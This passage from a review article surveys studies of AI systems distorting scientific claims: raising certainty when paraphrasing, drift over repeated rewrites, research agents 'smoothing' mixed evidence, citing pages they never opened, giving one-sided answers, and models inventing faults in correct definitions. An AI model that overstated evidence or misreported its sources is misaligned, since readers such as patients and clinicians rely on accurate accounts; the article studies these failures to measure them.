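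GPT-5.4 mini matched the group's average answer better than a typical annotator did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with an average of 0.34 for individuals. The model is a reasonable stand-in for one human rater, but the raters agreed so little that this is a weak standard. Rank correlation also measures only whether the judge orders the pairs correctly, from the largest drop in certainty to the largest rise. It doesn't measure where the judge sets the boundary between "slightly" and "no clear difference", which affects the headline percentages. A judge that reported a slight increase wherever most people saw none could still rank the pairs well while counting far too many as distorted.

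In an earlier check, Belem and colleagues built pairs of sentences with a known difference in certainty and tried a preliminary version of the judge on 100 pairs of each type. It caught 99 of the 100 planted decreases and 91 of the 100 planted increases. It also marked 13 of the 100 pairs meant to be equally certain as different, 9 as increases and 4 as decreases. Some of those 13 may contain real differences, since models wrote the variants. But if the final judge makes false alarms at a similar rate, they could account for much of the 12.5% that GPT-5.4 nano scored on simplified radiology, though not for a score of 75%.

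Most of the shifts were also slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs with a "clearly" verdict, the distortion rate in news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still increased certainty more often than they decreased it. The stricter figure is probably the better guide to harm for people who rely on the rewrites, because slight shifts are unlikely to affect their decisions. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our findings demonstrate", which is unlikely to alter any decision. But if a report says that a shadow "could represent" early pneumonia and the simplified version says it is pneumonia, the change could affect what the patient decides to do.

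Belem and colleagues checked their results by repeating the measurements with one of the older classifiers. It detected less distortion, at 29% to 42% for the five models on the news task and 6% to 13% for paraphrased radiology. The models still mostly raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but the result for Llama in radiology depended on the measuring tool. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings showed Llama lowering certainty more often than raising it, whereas the classifier detected increases in 11.8% of Llama's radiology paraphrases and decreases in 1.2%.

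### Whole abstracts and reports

People usually ask a model about a whole text rather than a single sentence. Belem and colleagues extended the test to 500 academic abstracts from 2020, which the models paraphrased or summarised in one sentence, and to the complete findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge now had to match each claim in the rewrite to one in the source before comparing the two, so a claim the rewrite left out could not count as distorted.

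Certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims from abstracts, well below the rates for single sentences, but the changes were much more one-sided. Increases outnumbered decreases by 3.1 to 1 for GPT-5.4 nano and by 11.3 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the matched sentences, and for Llama decreases slightly outnumbered increases.

These ratios are the least reliable numbers in the paper, because no human raters have tested the document-level judge as they tested the sentence-level one. For radiology, Belem and colleagues tried it on 160 pairs with deliberately inserted changes, but they also used those pairs to improve its instructions. They had no such set for abstracts. The lower rates for whole documents are encouraging if they hold up, since rewriting whole documents is the more common use. The ratios also suggest that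 when a model changes the certainty of a claim in an abstract, it usually makes the claim firmer. Depending on the model, between about one in twelve and one in four of these changes made the claim more tentative.

### When a model rewrites its own rewrite

A finding may pass through several models before it reaches a reader. A press officer might use one to draft a release, a journalist might use another to turn the release into a story, and the reader might ask a chatbot to summarise the story. Belem and colleagues imitated such a chain by having each model they tested paraphrase its own output for five rounds. They compared every version with the original sentence.

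In science, most of the change came in the first round, but in radiology, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed below 15% for every model except Llama. In one chain, "could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". No single step looks like a serious error, so an editor who compared each version only with the one before might well have approved them all.

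One possible reason the radiology sentences drifted further towards certainty is that they had more hedges to lose, with 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific findings. But half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they were uncertain, which partly explains the higher density. Ordinary reports are mostly flat statements such as "the right lung is clear", so they would probably drift less.

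Earlier "broken telephone" experiments, named after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along, looked at properties of the text other than certainty. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news item began with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle. By the tenth round a bus had received the fine, and by the hundredth a small car was receiving compensation after an explosion. Facts survived far better in chains through French than in chains through Thai. The models also lost facts steadily when they only rephrased the English text. They had between seven and nine billion parameters, small even for 2025, so the experiment shows how errors build up but not how fast they would do so in current systems.

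Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. They wanted to know whether texts with different starting points end up in the same place. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

final = I + s × initial.

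If s lies between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly brings a text closer to the value I / (1 − s), wherever it began. Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor, and 1 − s its strength. If I is 3 and s is 0.5, for example, the attractor is 6. A text that starts at 2 moves to 4, then 5, then 5.5, and a text that starts at 10 moves to 8, then 7, then 6.5. Every combination of model, task and property they tested had such an attractor. The attractors were weaker when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning than when they could continue it freely.

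Neither experiment measured certainty, but the idea of an attractor helps interpret the results on certainty. The scientific findings seem to have settled after one round, while five rounds are too few to show where the radiology sentences would settle. Perez and colleagues also found that a model's first output can be a poor guide to its later ones. On one task, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B after the first step, but much more toxic text after nine. Similarly, a model that preserves certainty well in a single rewrite could be a poor choice for a long chain.

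Repeated rewriting doesn't always make a paragraph sound more certain. When Liao and colleagues had models polish the same paragraph three times, the models added almost no unsupported qualifications and retracted almost no claims. When each round instead began with the model criticising the paragraph as a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol had retracted 18% of the authors' claims after one round and 24% after two, compared with 1.2% and 2.5% for Claude Opus 5.5.

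### Fewer hedges in published abstracts

Researchers use language models to write papers, so hedges may be disappearing before anyone asks an AI to summarise them. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared the abstracts of 44,946 papers at four machine-learning conferences from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed.

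The fall is small in absolute terms. The abstracts averaged 177 words, so hedges went from about one in every three abstracts to about one in every four. The effect size was also tiny, at −0.081 on a scale where 0 means no difference. With so many papers, even a slight shift is very unlikely to be chance. The decline also appeared separately at the two largest conferences, at 31.1% for NeurIPS and 20.7% for ICLR.

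Jang and colleagues argue that the pattern fits language models removing cautious wording. If the field's norms had become bolder, they reason, assertive words should have increased as hedges declined. That isn't a strong argument, because authors can drop "may" without adding "demonstrate". Comparing two periods also can't separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes in machine learning after 2022, including changes in what the papers were about. The researchers did not record who had used a model, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't adjust for topic or paper length. Hedging might also have been declining before ChatGPT was released.

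Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, estimated the existing trend in hedging across about 639,000 preprints (papers posted before peer review) and checked whether it changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The trend shifted downwards in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, but upwards in medicine. If language models were removing hedges in every field, the trend in medicine should not have shifted upwards. However, the medical preprints have an unusual baseline because they begin in June 2019, so most of the period before ChatGPT falls within the pandemic. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute any of the individual changes to language models.

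Evidence from engineering links the decline in hedging more closely to AI. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write? (2026)* found that hedging in that field's abstracts dropped markedly from about 2024, mostly in abstracts that a model had probably influenced. The rest showed a smaller decline, which may come from AI-assisted abstracts that the study failed to identify. It remains unclear whether the models removed hedges or whether authors who use models already hedged less. Comparing drafts from before and after a model edited them would answer this far better than counting words in the published versions.

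## What happens when AI merges many sources into one report?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, collects documents and writes a report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a basic design with two tools. A search returns a title, a link and a short snippet for each result, while a fetch returns the text of a page. The agent alternates between the two, then writes its report.

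Readers can check a summary of one paper against that paper's own conclusion, but a report based on thirty papers may contain a conclusion that appears in none of them. Suppose four trials found that a drug worked, and two trials in older patients found that it didn't. An AI system could report that the drug works and cite only the four successful trials. Each citation would be accurate, but the report would mislead an older patient.

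A faithful report must reflect how the studies relate to one another. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes four situations: the findings are compatible, they seem to conflict only because the studies were done under different conditions (as in the drug example), they conflict outright, or they are too limited to answer the question. Reports are inaccurate when they present the findings as compatible in all four situations.

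Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this failure smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence that is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. It differs from a hallucination because at least some of the evidence supports part of it.

Merging several sources seems to be harder for AI than summarising one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked the components of three open-source research systems for unsupported statements and citation errors. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled outputs, while a component that summarised all the documents returned for a query made mistakes in 62%. The systems used different language models, which may explain part of the gap.

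### Scoring one claim

Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing with SmoothScore, a five-step procedure. GPT-5-mini carries out the first four steps and GPT-5 gives the final score. Their worked example comes from a report on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

The first step extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any hedges and conditions attached to each. One conclusion here was that this kind of training will become "a mainstream component" of how developers build reasoning models.

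The second step searches the full text of the documents the report cites, including those it cites for other claims. A support agent looks for evidence in favour of the claim, and a skeptic agent looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The support agent found 61 items, including a report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. The skeptic agent found 77. One described a strong reasoning model trained on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, and another reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was limited at writing and answering general questions.

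In the third step, the system identifies which aspects of the claim the documents discuss, and in the fourth it groups the evidence by aspect. For this claim, the aspects included gains on tasks with checkable answers, the reliability of the checking programs, and the cost of training. Of these three, only the gains had more evidence for the claim than against it, by 31 items to 9.

In the last step, the judge asks how much the claim would have to change to match the evidence.

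| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Revise the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the main point |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The claim about reinforcement learning scored 2, even though the skeptic agent had found more evidence than the support agent. The judge's instructions are to consider what it would take to refute the claim as worded, rather than count pieces of evidence. The claim was that the method will be "a mainstream component", which leaves room for other methods to succeed. The judge required only a caveat that the method depends on a reliable way to check answers.

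A claim that one approach beats another is easier to undermine. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote that representing images as tokens, the units in which language models process text, looked more promising than an architecture centred on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. One of its sources was the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. In other cited papers, diffusion models or hybrids scaled better. The judge gave the claim a 4.

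### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues scored about 5,700 claims from reports on 125 questions from four benchmarks. They call a score of 3 or more material smoothing and 4 or more severe. The table shows each system's lowest and highest percentages across the four benchmarks. The last column shows how many of the links cited in its reports each system had opened.

| System | Materially smoothed (%) | Severely smoothed (%) | Cited links opened (%) |
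|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27 | 1–3 | 16–30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32 | 2–4 | 9–19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54 | 3–8 | 0–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60 | 5–9 | 1–4 |
| DR Tulu | 59–68 | 7–13 | under 1 |
| QUEST | 55–73 | 12–23 | 29–74 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93 | 22–35 | unknown |

More than 22% of claims were materially smoothed in every combination of system and benchmark. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was between 85% and 93%. Most smoothed claims scored 3, meaning their main point was defensible but they lacked an important qualification.

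Gemini also drew on the most documents, averaging 31 to 49 per report, compared with 9 to 15 for Luna. But the evidence that smoothing increases with the amount of material is weak. When Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports by the same system, the number of documents made almost no difference to smoothing. QUEST, an open-source agent, used about as few documents as Luna but smoothed far more claims.

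The questions were also likely to lead to smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues selected open-ended questions that required drawing on a body of literature, keeping only 18 of 66 candidates from one benchmark and 17 of 101 from another. The study's other 90 questions came from benchmarks on AI research and computer science. A request for a single fact would probably produce less smoothing.

### Three patterns

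Agents sometimes combine separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested, which Singha Roy and colleagues call unsupported composition. One report discussed three ways to reduce the computing that large AI models need: discarding redundant input, using only part of the network at a time, and stopping a calculation early. It said that using all three "ensures" that enormous models can run without a sharp rise in delay, a claim that scored 3. Each technique saves computing in some settings, but each also adds overhead, and the sources had not tested them together.

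Scope expansion is the same overgeneralisation seen in summaries of single papers, except that other sources in the same report may contradict the wider claim. In a claim that scored 4, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that models trained by reinforcement learning cope with unfamiliar problems, while models trained on worked examples tend to memorise and struggle with anything new. Its sources contained good evidence for this in particular experiments, but also direct evidence that training on examples can generalise and sometimes does better than reinforcement learning.

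The third pattern, premature closure, is language that treats an open question as settled. One report said that a technique for training a shared model without pooling institutions' data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between those data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the sources, performance still falls as the data become more different, and attacks on privacy remain possible. The claim scored 5. It also fails the test for harmful loss, because a hospital manager could reasonably conclude from it that patient records needed no further protection.

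The wording of a question can also encourage smoothing. Asking which of two approaches "appears more promising" assumes that one is, and agents tend to drop qualifications as they justify their choice. Requests for an overview can lead agents to present one finding as true of the whole subject.

### How far to trust the scores

Two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, scored 73 of the claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The GPT-5 judge matched the first annotator almost as often, at 56% and 93%.

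Agreement was less reassuring on whether smoothing was material. The first annotator gave a score of 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high. The two annotators also disagreed with each other about where to draw this line (kappa was 0.62), so the judge may be no worse than another person. Still, the percentages in the table depend heavily on where the line falls.

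The judge's scores may also overstate the differences between systems. On the 73 claims, the judge gave Luna an average of 1.71 and Gemini 3.04. The first annotator gave them 1.96 and 2.71, which cuts the gap by almost half. When Singha Roy and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it gave Luna 2.88 and Gemini 4.42. All the raters ranked the three systems in this sample in the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than the percentages.

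A separate check tested whether the support and skeptic agents collect useful evidence. After Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using that evidence, graders scored the reports 4.4 and 12.0 points higher, respectively, on criteria that experts had written for the questions. This suggests the evidence is useful, but it doesn't show that the agents find everything that matters, and contrary evidence they miss can't affect the score.

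### Citing pages without opening them

An agent can easily miss a qualification if it never opens the document. On the largest benchmark, Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, or 19%, and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page it had opened. It mostly worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. A snippet might contain a paper's headline result, but it is much less likely to include the conditions described in the methods section.

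Sonnet 5 opened 34 (2%) of the 1,458 documents it cited, but it may have read more of them than that. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could count the pages Sonnet 5 fetched in full but couldn't see how much it read through search alone. Gemini Deep Research doesn't show its browsing steps at all.

An agent can open a page without seeing all of it. QUEST opened 74% of its cited links on the same benchmark but smoothed more than half of its claims. A second model reads each page and passes QUEST extracts relevant to what it was looking for, so contrary findings may never reach it. Supplying the full documents, with instructions to stay within the evidence, cut material smoothing by more than half, so unread pages are probably part of the cause.

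The choice of documents also matters, but SmoothScore can't detect problems with it because it compares a report only with the sources the report cites. If an agent finds the four successful drug trials but misses the other two, its claim could still get a perfect score. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) points out that searches can become one-sided without any single bad decision. An early supporting study leads the agent to run similar queries, which find more supporting studies, and the agent stops before it finds a counterexample.

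One experiment tested whether the order of sources affects which ones a model reads. Two small models searched the studies behind 200 medical review questions, and each study had a score from −1 to 1 for which side it favoured. The same studies were always available, but supporting studies came first in one condition and opposing studies came first in another. On average, changing the order shifted the mean score of the studies a model opened by 0.24. Some of that shift could be chance, because each search lasted only four rounds.

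### What other checks miss

Checking citations is the usual way to test a research agent, and it catches serious problems. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the leading commercial ones, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching made this worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, accuracy fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

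This method compares each sentence with its own source, so the misleading report on the drug trials would pass. It may also wrongly reject a sentence that correctly combines facts from two papers, because neither paper supports the whole sentence on its own.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks citations and adds a test of balance. The audit splits an answer into statements and records which sources each statement cites and which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in which the cited source supports the statement. For debate questions, the audit also labels statements as for or against the position implied by the question, and it counts an answer as one-sided unless it contains at least one of each.

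A test in August 2025 gave nine public systems 303 questions, 168 of them debate questions. In its deep research mode, GPT-5 had the best citations of any research agent tested. About 79% were accurate, and only 12.5% of its relevant statements lacked support from any listed source. Yet 54.7% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Copilot's Think Deeper mode. The measure is crude, because an answer passes if it includes a single sentence for the other side, and it doesn't account for whether the evidence is balanced. Still, the results show that a system can cite sources accurately and give one-sided answers.

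Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, look for disagreement among the documents themselves. A model labels every document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The first of their two measures is the share of claims with at least one document on each side. The second measures how much of the evidence is against a claim. If D⁺ is the set of supporting documents and D⁻ the set of contradicting ones, each claim scores

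|D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|),

and the measure is the average over all claims. A claim with three supporting documents and one contradicting document would score 0.25.

Three models wrote short reports on 100 topics, using documents known to disagree. Between 50% and 56% of the claims had documents both for and against them, and the second measure averaged between 0.14 and 0.19. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts barely helped. Detailed instructions lowered the share of claims with documents on both sides from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3 32B.

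Part of the problem may be how ConflictScore splits a report into claims. If a model writes that one study found a benefit and another found none, ConflictScore can treat the two halves as separate claims, each contradicted by the other study, and so count a balanced passage as two failures. SmoothScore reduces this risk by extracting whole conclusions with their qualifications.

ConflictScore can also miss smoothing when no document contradicts the claim. It counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of the claim. In the example of the three cost-saving techniques, each paper could support the part about its own technique, and none would report that the combination fails, because none tested it. The same goes for a set of short trials that all favour a drug but don't show that it works for years.

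### Comparing reports with expert reviews

In medicine, AI answers can be checked against Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a health question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on the questions from 268 recent reviews. A model split the answers into individual facts and compared these with the reviews. Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Since a single contradiction was enough for an answer to be counted, many of these answers may have been mostly right.

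When an agent's answer contradicts a review, the agent seems more likely to have merged the evidence wrongly than to have found the wrong studies. Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 answers and found errors in merging the evidence in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6. In some answers, the agent overstated evidence that was "very uncertain".

Google's AI Overviews and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, could find the experts' conclusions in the reviews online, but 56.3% and 50.8% of their answers, respectively, still contained a contradiction. With the reviews blocked, newer models do better than earlier ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a combined measure of correctness and coverage, where 1 is perfect, while the best of the original eight systems scored 0.337.

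## Do technical terms keep their meaning when AI explains one field to another?

An explanation can keep every qualifier and hedge from its source and still mislead, because readers may understand the words differently from the experts who wrote them. The technical term often stays the same, so comparing the two texts won't reveal that readers draw a different conclusion from it.

### How a term can shift

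Some words have separate technical meanings in two fields. In statistics, if θ̂ is an estimate of some quantity θ, its bias is

bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ,

where E[θ̂] is the average estimate over many repeated samples. One textbook way of estimating how much a population varies has a bias of −10% when the sample contains ten observations, no matter who does the calculation. In law, a biased judge or expert witness is one who favours a side. A lawyer who reads that a forensic laboratory "used a biased estimator" may therefore take a routine remark about a formula as an accusation. The opposite mistake is just as easy, since an unbiased estimator doesn't make the person using it impartial.

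Bao, Shiue and colleagues (2025) give the example of "stimulus" in *Words as Bridges*. Psychologists usually use the word for something that participants perceive in an experiment, and management researchers use it for a fiscal measure meant to increase economic activity. Fields also use different words for similar ideas. Psychologists who study creativity write about "examples", while engineers write about "inspirations" and "precedents". A model that missed this connection might tell a psychologist that engineers have never studied the topic.

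Readers can also take a technical word in its everyday sense. A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely when there is no real effect. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 20,000 people and a placebo to another 20,000, and the drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 1 mmHg. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the difference is almost seven times its standard error, so it is highly significant. A drop that small would still make little difference to any one patient, but someone who reads that the drug "significantly lowers blood pressure" will probably expect a large one.

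Researchers themselves encourage readers to misread "significant" as "important". *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) criticises the habit of dropping the word "statistical" and writing only of "significant differences", which makes a result sound important. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) argues that researchers often confuse the statistical and everyday meanings in their own reasoning, and a survey in *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) found that researchers in language technology often had trouble interpreting statements containing "significant". An AI system explaining a paper can't always tell from the wording which meaning the authors intended.

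The hardest case is a concept with no counterpart in the reader's field. Bao and colleagues describe how information scientists borrowed the French word *flâneur*, a man who wanders around Paris with no aim except to experience the city, to name a new way of exploring information. Keeping the French word shows readers they have something to learn. If a translator had replaced it with "browser", readers would have assumed they already understood the idea.

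### What an analogy brings with it

Explainers often use an analogy when a reader has no matching concept. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, quote an international standard that defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements "left inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element". A model could tell a hospital manager that a standby server is like a car's spare tyre. The comparison is right about the main point, because both sit idle until something fails.

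But the manager also knows that a car has to stop while somebody fits the spare, and that some spares are only good for a short, slow trip. A standby server may take over automatically within seconds and do everything the original did, so the manager could wrongly conclude that the hospital needs technicians on call all night. If the standby server does need someone to switch it on and the model has compared it to an emergency light, the manager could wrongly conclude that nobody needs to be on call. In both cases the analogy implies an answer to a question that the definition leaves open, so it fails the test for harmful loss. Adding one sentence can be enough to prevent the mistake, such as "Unlike a spare tyre, the standby server takes over automatically".

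### What older theories predict

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists on either side of a major change in theory can use the same words for different things. Astronomers before Copernicus classed the Sun, but not the Earth, as a planet. Kuhn called such theories incommensurable, meaning that no neutral language can express both without loss. The meanings of "planet", "Earth" and "motion" changed together, so replacing one word at a time doesn't work. If Kuhn is right, an AI system that swaps each technical term for a familiar one will fail where the fields differ most. It could do better by teaching related terms together, since Kuhn thought that people could learn a second scientific language.

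Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied how people cooperate without agreeing on meanings. In 1989 they described a zoology museum in Berkeley where scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and administrators all worked with the same specimens and maps. They called these boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing. A written AI summary could be a boundary object for a committee, whose members could all work from it while understanding some of its terms differently. Those differences would do no harm until a decision depended on one of the terms. If each member instead asked a chatbot for a personal explanation, the committee would have no shared text in which to discover the disagreement.

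In *Image and Logic* (1997), Peter Galison compared contact between groups of physicists to trade between peoples who speak different languages. Traders can develop a simple shared language, which can grow into a full one. Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, give biochemistry as the model case, because it combined parts of the languages of chemistry and biology. They also argue that a new shared language is only one of several ways groups overcome translation problems. If Galison is right, the fields themselves have to work out the shared vocabulary through repeated exchanges. An AI system could suggest words, but a single explanation wouldn't let the two sides correct each other.

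Harry Collins and Robert Evans make the most direct prediction about AI, partly because their theory grew out of arguments about whether computers could be intelligent. In *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), they argue that someone can learn to understand a field by talking at length with its experts, without ever doing the work. They call this interactional expertise. Collins, a sociologist, acquired it among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and could eventually argue with them about detector noise. According to a boldly worded version of the theory, such a person can become indistinguishable from a practising expert in any test that involves only language.

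Collins and Evans do not think training on text is enough for a language model to master a field's language, because by "language" they mean a social practice full of unspoken knowledge. Collins has long held that computers cannot be socialised into that practice. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, add that experts learn from one another what not to read. Models have no such experience, so they would be expected to sound fluent and usually repeat the mainstream view, but make mistakes that anyone in the community would catch.

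The researchers tested this by asking several models to write up an impossible discovery, in which the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None mentioned that LIGO could not have detected a system with such a large black hole, because the frequency would be too low. The result fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. The researchers told the models that the detection had happened, so some may have been following instructions. They also didn't ask physicists from outside the field, who might have missed the frequency problem too.

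Collins and Evans complain that people use "trading zone" and "boundary object" as if naming a communication problem explained how people solve it. These terms, too, have lost much of their meaning as they moved between fields.

### Testing models on definitions

A model can explain a term correctly only if it has learned what the term means. Ejaz and colleagues tested this with 4,618 definitions from the software standard that defines standby redundancy. They made a false version of each one, either by swapping key words for related ones or by deleting a phrase that limited the definition. The models then classified each definition as correct or false. The table gives the percentage of correct definitions they accepted and of false ones they rejected.

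| Model | Correct definitions accepted (%) | Swapped words caught (%) | Missing phrases caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 98.3 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2 | 99.0 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 96.0 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3 | 98.7 | 94.4 |

Most of the models caught nearly all the false definitions, but largely because they rejected almost everything. Averaging each model's success rates on correct and false definitions gives scores from 56% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers read samples of the correct definitions that the models had rejected and found that most models had invented faults. By contrast, 62% of the objections from GPT-5.2 with reasoning made sense but held the definition to a stricter standard than necessary.

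Every model missed deleted phrases more often than swapped words. Of the 69 false definitions that no model caught, 62 had a phrase missing. The models sometimes filled in the phrase themselves. When "in a primary element" was deleted from the definition of standby redundancy, GPT-5.2 explained that the spare starts when the primary element fails, then accepted the incomplete definition. A reader who already knows the subject would also fill in the phrase without noticing, but a newcomer would lack that information, and a model asked to check the explanation might not flag the omission.

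The low acceptance rates are harder to interpret. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a place for the definition but none for the term. If the models were not given the term, they had to infer what the sentence was meant to define, and rejecting it was often reasonable. An automatic procedure deleted the phrases, so an engineer might still accept some of the shortened definitions. The difference between the results for swapped words and missing phrases is better evidence because both used the same prompt.

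Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on medical terms, including everyday words with a clinical meaning, such as "tears" for torn muscle. One was a general version and the other had extra training on medical text. The general model chose the right definition from five options 76.1% of the time and the medical one 74.1%, a difference too small to show which is better. When asked whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon, the general model was right 58.8% of the time and the medical one 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

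The two models made opposite mistakes on this second task. In 367 of the 368 cases that only the medical model got wrong, it labelled an ordinary term as jargon. In 196 of the 197 cases that only the general model got wrong, it missed a piece of jargon, sometimes an everyday word in its clinical sense. Missing jargon is the more dangerous error in an explanation for patients, because a model that doesn't identify "tears" as a technical term is unlikely to explain it. Both models are small and far behind current ones, so the pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. Extra training in a field evidently doesn't guarantee a better grasp of its vocabulary.

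### Translation between languages is not the same test

Several studies test technical terms in translation between human languages. *DMDTEval* (Man, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests words whose meaning depends on the subject, across 13 domains and four language pairs. The paper describes language models' performance on this mix of domains as less satisfactory than their remarkable results in translation generally.

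Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, asked four models for the French equivalents of 160 English terms from earth science and language technology. A term like "cloud" is difficult because it means one thing to an earth scientist and another to a computer scientist. One model's main suggestion for "megathrust earthquake" was *séisme de mégaséquence* instead of the correct *séisme de méga-chevauchement*, which refers to one mass of rock being pushed over another. A reader who doesn't know the subject would have no reason to suspect the mistake. The models' stated confidence wasn't much help in spotting errors because it stayed high for many wrong answers, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its confidence more than the others when it was wrong.

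One project used language models to translate journal articles into 28 languages. Another model wrote questions about each original article and answered them from the translation, scoring 95.9% on average. But when 15 researchers read their own papers in their native languages, a third thought the model had "overtranslated" many technical terms and would have preferred the familiar English ones. A translation can therefore preserve the details covered by a comprehension test while using terms unfamiliar to some researchers in the field.

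These studies test translation between languages, which is a narrower task than explaining one discipline to another. A French seismologist and an English one share the concept of a megathrust earthquake, so the translator only has to find the right word. An economist may lack the concept, so the right word may not be enough.

Bao and colleagues trained a separate numerical map of words for each field, placing words that appear in similar contexts close together. They then rotated one map until its overall shape matched the other's, so that a researcher could enter a term from one field and see the nearest terms from the other. In two case studies with PhD-level scholars, the tool found more new and relevant connections than methods that didn't align the fields, and did about as well as a strong language model.

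The tool is useful for finding ideas, but it doesn't show that two terms mean the same thing. In one illustration, the alignment moved "examples" in psychology close to "substitutes" in management research. Bao and colleagues suggest that this pairing could inspire new ways of thinking about creativity, but a psychologist who treated the words as equivalent would be badly misled. A search by distance also returns a nearest term for every word, even when the other field has no equivalent concept.

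None of these studies had a model explain a finding from one discipline to specialists in another and then checked what those specialists concluded. The evidence that AI changes the meaning of terms between disciplines is therefore mostly individual examples and tests on related tasks. In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could ask statisticians to write down what follows from a result and what doesn't, then see which of those statements lawyers accept after reading a model's explanation. They would also need a comparison group of lawyers who read a human statistician's explanation, since *Generics in science communication* found that laypeople and scientists interpret even ordinary wording differently.

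### When the source has already shifted the word

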